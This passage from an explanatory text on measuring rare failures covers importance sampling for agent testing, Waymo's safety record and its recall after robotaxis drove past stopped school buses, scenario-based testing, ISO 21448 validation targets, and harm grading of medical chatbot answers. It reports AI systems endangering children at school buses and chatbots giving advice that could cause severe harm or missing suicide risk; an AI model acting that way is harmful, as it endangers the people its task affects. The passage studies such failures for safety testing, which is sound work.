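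The researchers also tried a simpler method, running the finished humanoid agent on every start that had caused a failure during training. This took a median of 10,000 episodes, but it would have made one agent look safe because it had learned to handle all of those starts, even though it still failed on others.

### Importance sampling

The predictor can also help to estimate a failure rate by importance sampling. The calculation requires three quantities for each input x:

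- p(x), how often the input occurs in use
- q(x), how often it occurs in the test, known as the proposal distribution
- f(x), the probability that the agent fails on it

The failure rate in use, F, is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all inputs. The tester draws inputs from q and records a score for each run, which is 0 for a success and p(x)/q(x) for a failure. An input that is ten times as common in the test as in use therefore counts for a tenth of a failure. The average score in the long run is the sum of

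q(x) × f(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x)f(x)

which is F, so the estimate is unbiased. The cancellation works only if q(x) is above zero wherever p(x)f(x) is above zero. Under this support condition, the test must be able to reach every input on which the agent might fail in use.

The choice of q determines how much the estimate varies. The variance of one score is the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x), minus F². Since F is fixed, the best proposal minimizes that sum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and because q adds up to 1, the sum is at least the square of the sum of p(x)√f(x). It reaches this minimum when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x), so the tester should sample inputs in proportion to how common they are times the square root of their failure probability.

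Suppose an agent can fail only on a known 1% of inputs, and it fails on 1% of those. Its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The tester wants to estimate that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value.

| Share of runs in the failure region | Score for each failure | Runs needed | Failures expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (ordinary sampling) | 1 | about 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.02 | about 20,000 | 100 |
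| 100% (best proposal) | 0.01 | about 10,000 | 100 |

All three tests need about 100 failures, and importance sampling only produces them faster. Sending half of the runs to the region reduces the work by 98%, and sending all of them there reduces it by 99%.

If failures differ in cost, the tester multiplies each score by the loss. With heavy-tailed losses, the variance can still be infinite.

### Estimating the rate with a predictor

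Nobody knows f(x) in advance, so DeepMind's researchers substituted their predictor for it. They drew starting conditions at random and accepted each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure rate. They ran the agent only on the accepted starts and weighted each failure to correct for its chance of being accepted. A poor predictor makes the estimated failure rate less precise but does not bias it, as long as every start that could lead to failure has a predicted failure rate above zero.

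Estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. This took 750 episodes for the driver, compared with 11,000 for random testing, and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 510,000. These reductions, by factors of about 14 and 34, are much smaller than those for finding a failure. Estimating the rate requires samples of every kind of failure, whereas a search can succeed by returning to one weak spot.

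The estimates also helped in choosing between versions of an agent. By the end of the evaluation, random testing had found no failures in 36 of the 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training, so it could not rank those 36. The guided method picked a version that failed less than a third as often as the one random testing would be expected to select. The most reliable version was not always the latest, because the failure rate rose and fell during training.

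### Failures outside the proposal

These estimates depend on the finished agent's failures being related to those of its predecessors. The results support that assumption for these two tasks. The estimates settled near the true rates, whereas they would have varied wildly if the predictor had greatly underrated some common kind of failure. The researchers knew the true rates only from separate random tests of 5 million episodes for the driver and 20 million for the humanoid. Such a check would be impractical with real cars or much rarer failures.

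An agent might also develop a new weakness late in training. For example, a driving agent that learns to cut corners could start hitting the inside walls of turns, which earlier, slower versions never came near. A predictor trained on those earlier versions would have seen no such crashes in its training data, so it might not rate those corners as dangerous.

Suppose the agent in the worked example also fails half the time on another 0.1% of inputs, which nobody has identified. This raises the failure rate from 1 to 6 in 10,000. The table shows what happens in a test of 20,000 runs if the tester spreads the remaining runs over all inputs outside the known region in proportion to their frequency.

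| Share of runs in the known region | Chance of seeing none of the unknown failures | Effect of seeing one on the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% | adds 1 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 90% | adds 50 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 100% | cannot happen |

In the last row, the proposal gives the unknown region no weight, which breaks the support condition. The estimate converges to 1 in 10,000, a sixth of the true rate, and more runs only make this wrong estimate look more precise. In the middle row, the estimate is unbiased, but nine tests in ten give about 1 in 10,000 and most of the others give about 51 in 10,000. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* warns that a limited sample will often underestimate the rate if the predictor underrates some starts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

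DeepMind's researchers point to some protection against a predictor that misses failures. A predictor trained on weak agents usually overestimates the danger, and the humanoid's predictor gave higher failure probabilities to unfamiliar starts. They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if it includes several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. But if the predictor misses a very rare failure, random testing will probably miss it too, and the tester will still rely on the guided estimate.

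A defensive mixture keeps a fixed share of ordinary cases in the proposal itself. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α of the test from the suspected failure region and the rest from the normal distribution p. Then q(x) is at least (1 − α)p(x) everywhere, so no score can exceed 1/(1 − α). For N runs whose scores have a sample variance of V, they obtain an upper bound on the failure rate with confidence 1 − β:

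average score + √(2V × ln(2/β)/N) + 7 × ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)) × 1/(1 − α)

One test used a simulated drone that had to stay within height limits. The true failure rate was about 1.37%. After a million runs, the bound from targeted sampling was 1.38% and the bound from ordinary sampling was 1.43%. The map of the failure region missed some failures, which reduces the benefit of targeting that region.

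The method helps less when failures are much rarer than that. With α = 0.5, 95% confidence and no failures, the bound is about 17/N, whereas the rule of three gives 3/N for an ordinary test. Part of the difference comes from a loose formula, since the ordinary half of the runs alone would justify a bound of 6/N. But we can't get a bound below 6/N without assuming the map is accurate, because only the ordinary runs can reveal a failure outside the mapped region. The large savings in the worked example came from knowing where the failures were.

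### A commercial truck

Until recently, researchers had tried these search methods mostly on simple driving programs. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied two of the methods to the planning software of a self-driving truck from Torc Robotics. Torc supported the work, and three of the authors came from the company. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

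A standard academic driving model crashed in 40.1% of random simulations. The commercial software had no collisions in 2,000 random simulations, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on its collision rate in this scenario is 0.15%. Adaptive stress testing then caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. In those runs, an adversary chose the truck's position errors, so the result is consistent with the 0.15% bound.

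The second method trains a generative model on randomly drawn error patterns, keeps the most dangerous 30%, and repeats. It caused collisions in about 3% of 300 runs, but the errors behind them were far more probable than those from adaptive stress testing. The failures were also more varied, whereas adaptive stress testing kept finding versions of the same one. For a team that wants to know what might happen on the road, these roughly nine collisions are probably more useful than the hundreds from adaptive stress testing.

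Warner and colleagues classify five of the nine realistic collisions as planner failures. The other four were not the software's fault, because the truck would have needed to brake harder than it physically could.

To find out what the failures had in common, the team used principal component analysis, which reduces many error patterns to a few typical ones, and grouped 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing into three types. Applying the typical pattern of each type to the same scenario or a similar one caused collisions again. Errors to the left caused the collisions, but the pattern also included earlier, unnecessary errors to the right that the search program had added.

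The team assumed a distribution of sensor errors rather than measuring real ones. The distribution was meant to represent the largest errors a sensor could make and still meet its specification. If it does, a better sensor should make the truck at least as safe as in the simulation. But a failure rate calculated from this distribution would apply to a hypothetical sensor. ACAS X has a much firmer basis for p(x) because its encounter model was built from radar tracks.

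### How well simulated failures transfer

The weight p(x)/q(x) corrects for the tester's choice of cases, but not for a simulator in which the agent fails more or less often than it would in reality. If failures are a third as likely in the simulator as in reality, a tester can estimate the simulated rate to within 10% and still underestimate the real rate by about a factor of three.

The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) explains that a simulator that is easier than reality hides failures and creates false confidence, while one that produces failures of its own leads engineers to look for faults the vehicle does not have. It adds that failures found in simulation may transfer only partly to the physical vehicle, so each one needs checking before it counts as a real fault.

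*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared real driving with pure simulation, vehicle-in-the-loop tests, and mixed reality, which combines real and virtual elements. Only mixed reality reproduced the failures that occurred in real driving. The comparison points to the value of keeping the complexity of real sensor data, which is hard to simulate. This is a serious problem for large-scale searches, which depend on cheap runs in pure simulation.

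*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several firms, reports that participants found lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour costly or difficult to reproduce in simulation. New rendering techniques have narrowed the gap between simulation and reality but not closed it. Participants also said that how realistic a simulator must be depends on the purpose of the test. A simple simulator may be enough to test how a truck's planner reacts to a car at a given distance, but useless for testing whether the cameras would detect that car against a low sun.

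Collision avoidance is an easier case because ACAS X works mainly with positions and speeds rather than camera images. Katz and colleagues still consider flight tests essential, since simulation may not capture the full complexity of real operations.

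## Robotaxis, road miles and stopped school buses

Robotaxis carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, so their developers can test them over many miles of real traffic as well as in simulation. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would need to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of American drivers. The rule of three gives the same answer when applied to the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

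A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If nobody died, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers.

Even a very safe car could fail this test. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. Measuring the death rate takes far more miles than showing that it is below a limit. An estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

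### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The crash counts below are either published or calculated from its percentages. The intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human figure is exact.

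| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

Random variation cannot explain differences this large, so the remaining doubt is about the human benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%. The benchmark for serious injuries would have to be more than six times too high for Waymo's advantage to lose statistical significance. The data therefore show that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes, including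 serious ones, than the average driver on these cities' surface streets. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to using the average driver as a standard. They argue that comparing Waymo's sensor-laden cars with a human fleet full of old cars and distracted drivers mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, partly addressed this by comparing Waymo only with drivers of recent car models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers, and 92% fewer than all drivers. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be harder because nobody records how many miles they drive.

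The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found in its own comparison that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, according to Infobae.

### Deaths

Waymo includes deaths in its category of serious injury or worse but does not yet report them separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Even if no crash had been fatal, the upper confidence bound after 271.3 million miles would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate in RAND's calculation. One fatal crash would raise the bound to 1.75 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and three would raise it to 2.86. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads.

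Waymo also cites as evidence simulations in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software avoids the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but a set of human crashes cannot include a fatal mistake that only the software would make.

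### One record, many versions of the software

RAND's calculation assumes a constant failure rate, but Waymo changes its software frequently, and its safety record combines the miles of every version that has driven without a human. Waymo argues that splitting the miles would make each comparison less precise, and that researchers commonly pool different versions, or even manufacturers, when they study a safety technology. Recent driving also makes up more of the total because the fleet has grown.

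Pooling miles across software releases is reasonable for judging the service's effect on road safety so far, but it reveals much less about the current software. Suppose a release drives 16 million miles before being replaced. If nobody dies in those miles, the upper bound on its death rate is about 19 per 100 million miles, 17 times the human rate. A release that caused serious crashes ten times as often as Waymo's record suggests would still have a 17% chance of causing none over that distance.

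To decide whether a release is safe enough, Waymo checks it against acceptance criteria and sets out the evidence in a safety case. The company says it does not use the pooled record for this decision.

### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side.

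After a media report of the incident, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) said that the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week and that similar incidents had very likely happened before. In a later request for information, NHTSA said it was concerned that such behaviour could increase the risk of crashes and injuries.

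Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it on.

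Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing an increase in such incidents. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a formal recall of all 3,067 affected vehicles on 10 December. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions.

### Violations after the update

The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said that software updates were in place. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were arriving or leaving. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo refused and said its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses. Since the update took until 17 November to reach every car, the five incidents alone do not prove that the update failed.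 Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* includes the district's description of one incident in which the car drove on while a student was still in the road.

By early January 2026, the district knew of 20 incidents that school year, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). Another incident followed on 12 January, well after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

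In that incident, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car from a distance. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB is investigating this and similar incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. It has not yet determined the probable cause.

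On 9 November 2026, NHTSA said it had opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, with 19 documented violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the agency will look for the causes of the later incidents. Those causes may differ from the original fault. On 12 January, for example, the car stopped correctly, but a person then gave it the wrong answer.

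### Why the crash record did not reveal the fault

Waymo's injury figures were good throughout this period. The school-bus violations did not worsen them, because a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone is not counted in any of the company's crash rates.

The fault would be hard to see in those rates even if it did injure children. The fleet drove roughly 16 million miles on the August release while it was in general use, so the 12 citations work out to about one per 1.3 million miles. If one violation in 1,000 injured a child, the fleet would have one such injury every 1.3 billion miles. Over the same distance, it would have almost 900 injury crashes at its usual rate.

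Infobae quotes Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases. His warning about how people use the totals is fair, but it doesn't make the totals wrong. Waymo's cars can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still have a dangerous fault in one situation.

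Other rare situations have also led to recalls. Waymo recalled 3,791 systems in May because the software might slow a car down and then drive it into standing water on a higher-speed road (NHTSA, 2026). In June, the company recalled 3,871 systems that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed (NHTSA, 2026).

### A test set for stopped school buses

The recall report does not describe the tests that the August release had passed, so it is unclear from the report whether Waymo had tested this situation. The incidents show what such a test would have to include.

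Testers would need to count encounters with stopped buses rather than miles driven. By the rule of three, showing that a car illegally passes fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped buses takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation. If a robotaxi meets one stopped bus every 10,000 miles, collecting that many would take 30 million miles of ordinary driving, about twice the distance the August release covered. Driving during the summer holidays would add hardly any. Replaying one recorded encounter with small changes would not provide enough independent encounters either, because the results would be closely correlated.

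Each test would also have to run until the bus retracted its stop arm. In the recall report, the cars slowed or stopped and then drove on too early, so a test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a pass. The encounters would have to cover different directions of approach, since the Atlanta car came from a side street and the Austin car from the opposite direction. Some should include other drivers who pass the bus illegally, as five did in Austin.

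Testers should include the remote assistants too, because a test of the driving software alone would have missed the failure in the 12 January incident. They could measure how often assistants answer such questions wrongly and check what the car does after a wrong answer.

Finally, the developer would have to repeat the test for every release that could affect the result. The feature for priority vehicles predated the August release but caused this fault only after a different part of the software changed, so a clean result in July would not have ruled out the fault in September.

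### Scenario-based testing

Scenario-based testing extends this approach to driving as a whole. Testers divide driving into types of situation, such as merging into traffic or meeting a stopped bus, and test each type separately. For each type, they set ranges for details such as speed, distance and weather, and each test case uses a specific value for each detail. They may run the tests in a simulator, on a closed track or on the road.

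*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn the results into an overall failure rate. Each class's chance of failure is multiplied by its share of the situations a car meets, and the products are added, as with stratified medical test sets. Multiplying each product by the average loss from a failure in that class before adding gives the expected loss per situation.

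The table applies this to a hypothetical car.

| Class | Share of situations | Chance of failure | Cost of a failure | Failures per million situations | Loss per million situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following traffic | 90% | 1 in 1 million | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Turning across traffic | 9.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.99 | 99 |
| Stopped school bus | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

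Stopped school buses appear in only one situation in a thousand, but they account for about a third of the failures and 90% of the expected loss.

As with groups of patients, the calculated loss depends as much on each class's share of the driving as on the test results, and those shares change as cities build new roads and the service expands. A class that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the calculated loss, however dangerous it is. Testing a high percentage of the listed situations does not solve this, because coverage measures how much of the list testers have tried, not how likely the robotaxi is to fail.

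### When scenarios find more faults than miles

Developers also use these tests to find and fix faults. Zhao and colleagues show that neither random driving nor scenario-based testing, which concentrates on difficult situations, is always better for this. In their model, a single fault causes a failure in a random situation with probability q. If any test reveals the fault, the developer removes it completely.

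After t random tests, the chance that the fault is still there is (1 − q)^t. Suppose scenario-based testing divides the t tests equally among n classes, and the fault can cause failures in only one class, which makes up a share w of normal driving. If the tests within that class resemble normal driving, each one reveals the fault with probability q/w, and the chance of missing it in all t/n tests is (1 − q/w)^(t/n).

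Take a fault that causes one failure in 10,000 situations, a budget of 10,000 tests and ten classes with 1,000 tests each.

| Share of driving in the faulty class | Chance of missing the fault with random driving | Chance of missing it with scenario tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 37% | 37% |
| 50% | 37% | 82% |

When the faulty class is rare, scenario testing gives it far more tests than random driving would. When the class makes up half of all driving, random driving gives it 5,000 tests and scenario testing gives it only 1,000. The methods are equal when w is 1/n. (The paper's last sentence on this example states the second result the wrong way round, but its inequality is right.)

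A fault can also occur in every class of scenario, as when a camera sometimes fails to detect a person regardless of the setting. Scenario tests are then better than normal driving only if testers can pick cases that reveal the fault more often. Adaptive stress testing searches for such cases in simulation.

Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a car much safer. If scenario tests uncover ten faults that would each cause a crash once in a billion miles, fixing them all prevents one crash per 100 million miles. Fixing a single fault that causes a crash every 10 million miles prevents ten times as many. Random driving tends to find the common faults first, but it cannot be relied on to find one as rare and dangerous as the school-bus fault, so a developer needs both random driving and scenario tests.

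### Checking a simulator against the road

Most scenario tests take place in simulators. Zhao and colleagues suggest running comparable scenarios on the road and checking whether the two failure rates agree within a set margin. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road tests (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but by the paper's calculation they have only 83%. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and passes the check.

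The check works for near misses because they are fairly common. 500 road tests will usually contain no very rare failures, so a simulator that never produces one will appear to match the road results perfectly. Zhao and colleagues therefore say that testers also need evidence about the simulator itself, such as the quality of its physical models.

### From an acceptance criterion to a validation target

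The international standard ISO 21448 covers harm a vehicle causes even though nothing in it has broken, for instance because its software misinterprets a scene. The school-bus fault is this kind of problem. The standard distinguishes the acceptance criterion from the validation target, the test result developers use to argue that they have met the criterion.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out the standard's example of an automatic emergency brake that sometimes brakes for no reason:

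1. The developer identifies the dangerous behaviour, here unnecessary braking, which can cause a car behind to crash into the vehicle.
2. It chooses a benchmark. The example uses the rate of rear-end collisions among human drivers.
3. It turns the benchmark into an acceptance criterion A, usually with a safety factor to make it stricter.
4. It chooses a test and calculates the validation target. For a road test that permits no failures, the required distance is −ln(α)/A, where α is the accepted chance of passing a system that does not meet the criterion.

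Suppose drivers cover 3 trillion miles a year and have 1.5 million rear-end collisions, or one per 2 million miles. A safety factor of 2 sets the criterion at one per 4 million miles. With α at 5%, the validation target is 12 million miles with no unnecessary braking.

That is stricter than it needs to be, because most unnecessary braking doesn't cause a collision. ISO 21448 lets developers account for this by estimating three probabilities: that the circumstances make harm possible, that nobody can then prevent it, and that the result is severe enough to count. If another car is close behind in 20% of cases, its driver fails to stop in 10% of those, and every collision is severe enough to count, then 2% of unnecessary braking leads to harm. The car may then brake unnecessarily once every 80,000 miles, and the target falls to 240,000 miles.

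The shorter test is justified only if those estimates are right. If unnecessary braking actually led to a collision 10% of the time, the test should have been five times as long, and passing the shorter one would not reveal the error in the estimate.

### A target for stopped school buses

The same method gives a target for school buses. All the inputs here are hypothetical:

- The acceptance criterion is at most one seriously injured child per 10 billion miles.
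- When a car illegally passes a bus, a child is in its path 1% of the time. The car fails to avoid the child in 10% of those cases, and half of the impacts cause serious injury. One illegal pass in 2,000 therefore seriously injures a child, and the car may make one illegal pass per 5 million miles.
- Fleet records show with 97.5% confidence that a car meets a stopped bus no more than once every 10,000 miles. It may therefore pass at most one stopped bus in 500 illegally.
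- To show this with 97.5% confidence, the developer needs −ln(0.025) × 500, or about 1,845 independent encounters without an illegal pass.

The two steps each have a 2.5% chance of error, so the combined confidence is at least 95%. Showing that the system meets the same limit through ordinary driving would take 15 million miles without a violation. The August release had 12 citations in roughly 16 million miles, almost four times the permitted rate.

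If the car fails once, the developer has to modify the system as needed and start a new test rather than extend the old one. A company that releases new software every few weeks also has to start a new test with each release, even if the previous version passed, unless it can show that the change does not affect the result.

Betschinske and colleagues assess ten ways to shorten road tests, including splitting the criterion into smaller parts, simulation, and Bayesian methods such as the conservative Bayesian inference used for flight software. They find that several have potential but none can fully replace road testing. That conclusion is more credible because their study received funding from a company that makes driver assistance systems and would benefit from shorter tests.

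A target met in one set of conditions may also fail in another. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested software that detects cars with laser sensors and rejects any detection whose uncertainty is above a cut-off. They set the cut-off in one condition, such as clear weather, and checked whether it kept the share of wrong detections within a limit in another, such as rain. When they treated every frame as independent, some cut-offs clearly failed after the change. But frames from one drive are not independent, and when they counted whole recordings instead, neither of the two public datasets they used held enough data to show that any limit was met. By the same reasoning, a developer could not assume that a school bus target met in daylight would also be met at night.

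### Human drivers as the standard

ISO 21448 leaves the choice of acceptance criterion to the developer but lists several ways to justify one. The most familiar is to require that a vehicle cause less harm overall than human drivers do. This is appealing because people already accept the risk of human driving and the police record the crashes. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

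The main weakness of this criterion is that an overall improvement can hide an increased danger to one group. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, five of them children. Robotaxis that killed 50 people, ten of them children, would pass easily. A developer can prevent this by setting separate limits for children, pedestrians and other groups, though each limit needs its own evidence.

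Human behaviour can also be too low a standard. If a robotaxi were allowed to pass stopped school buses as often as people do, the conduct of the five other vehicles in Austin would count in its favour. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, whom the law does not regard as acceptable. A sober and attentive driver would be a stricter standard, but it is difficult to express as a crash rate because there is no mileage data for such drivers.

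### A fixed rate

A regulator can instead set a numerical criterion, as the EU does in Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The regulation gives an indicative figure of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, based on European accident data. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate in RAND's calculation. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours (750 million miles at that speed) without a death to show that its vehicles meet the criterion, and Waymo's whole record is equivalent to about 11 million hours.

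A fixed rate is easy to state in advance and hard for a company to reinterpret after a bad result. But the choice of unit matters, because a limit on deaths per hour permits half as many deaths per mile at 50 miles per hour as at 25. A single rate also ignores how dangerous the roads are, so a car could meet it easily in a quiet suburb and struggle in a busy city centre, even if it improved on human drivers in both. Like an average based on human drivers, it doesn't account for who bears the risk.

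The EU figure is not binding. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

### No unreasonable risk

ISO 21448 and Waymo's safety case both use the absence of unreasonable risk as the overall goal. This goal is broader than any crash rate, and a developer can apply it to each hazard separately. The developer can decide that driving past children at a school bus is unacceptable even if no child has been hurt. NHTSA's defect inquiry likewise began with a single violation and no injury.

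The objection is that "unreasonable" has no fixed value. The developer usually decides what it means, runs the tests and judges the results, and outsiders may see only the conclusion. Waymo says that it uses acceptance criteria for each release and has its process independently analysed, but outsiders cannot tell from its public safety data whether those criteria were strict enough. IIHS president David Harkey says in Infobae's report that the current data collection system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

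A developer could combine the three approaches by using human crash rates as a minimum standard for the whole fleet, a fixed limit for deaths, and separate limits for hazards such as school buses. The hazard limits protect people only from hazards that someone has listed, but they are the most practical to test before a release because a few thousand well-chosen encounters can provide evidence that would otherwise take millions of miles to gather.

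## Chatbots in medical and crisis conversations

Bad advice from a chatbot rarely leaves a record of the harm it did, as police reports and insurance claims do for a robotaxi crash, because the company usually doesn't learn what the person did next. Testers have to judge the likely harm from the text of the answer, so the severity of each error can be as uncertain as its frequency.

### How testers grade severity

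*Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, an early study of medical chatbots, borrowed a scale that American hospitals use to report incidents. Its grades are death, severe or life-threatening injury, moderate harm, mild harm and no harm. Raters judged that 29.7% of the answers from one model, Flan-PaLM, could lead to harm. The study warns that physicians often disagree substantially about the severity of even real incidents, where they know far more about the circumstances.

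Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked doctors to grade possible actions instead of whole answers. They chose 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, spread over ten specialties. Eight language models suggested good and bad actions for each case, and doctors reduced these to 4,249 distinct options. Three doctors then rated every option from 1 to 9. Low scores mean the action would do more harm than good, and high scores mean the patient should get it. A score above 7 means leaving the action out would cause at least moderate harm.

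A model can therefore err by recommending a harmful action (commission) or by leaving out a necessary one (omission). Both kinds of error are counted according to the severity the doctors assigned.

The three doctors' scores fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. This is a loose measure of agreement, because scores of 7, 8 and 9 meet it even though they imply different degrees of harm. Wu and colleagues graded an error as severe only if all three doctors did, and otherwise gave it a lower grade. This rule guards against one alarmist rater but undercounts severe errors. If each doctor independently recognised 90% of them, only 73% would be graded severe.

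Severity scales for crisis conversations also have to cover omissions, which a test that looks only for dangerous statements would miss. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a language model graded chatbots' conversations with users who might be suicidal. Of the 90 ratings of whether the chatbot had confirmed the risk, 45 were "high potential for harm" because the chatbot had not found out whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

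The amount of time doctors can give limits the size of such tests. Wu and colleagues had doctors rate the options once, and an automatic grader now compares each model's answer with the rated list. *No-Harm-Jury: A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) proposes that a jury of language models judge the harm itself. That would take much less of doctors' time, but models that miss the same kinds of harm could agree on the wrong grade.

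### What NOHARM found

The 2026 version of NOHARM presents each case in its original form and in ten altered forms, for a total of 1,100 tasks. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. A reference model that always recommends doing nothing reached 37%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

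Omissions' share of severe errors is partly due to which actions are on the list. In the first version of the study, which covered 31 models, omissions caused 76.6% of severe errors, but they also caused 63.9% when a program picked actions at random. Still, *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* found a similar pattern in hospital records for poisoned patients. Records written by GPT-5.1 averaged 1.45 omissions, compared with 0.68 in physicians' records, while the number of fabrications did not differ significantly.

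Results for different forms of the same case correlate at 0.5 to 0.85, so the 1,100 tasks provide only about as much statistical information as 116 to 183 independent ones. Wu and colleagues account for this in their confidence intervals by resampling whole cases. They also caution that the harm rates describe the selected cases, not real clinical events. Physicians chose the cases for their detail and clinical significance, and in practice a doctor might catch the error.

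Ordinary benchmarks predicted safety only moderately well. In the first version, the safety score had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. These correlations account for 37% and 41% of the variation in safety between models. Safety had no significant correlation with MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, so a high exam score would have given a hospital little assurance that a model was safe. However, a comparison of 31 models could easily miss a weak correlation.

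### HealthBench and the worst of k answers

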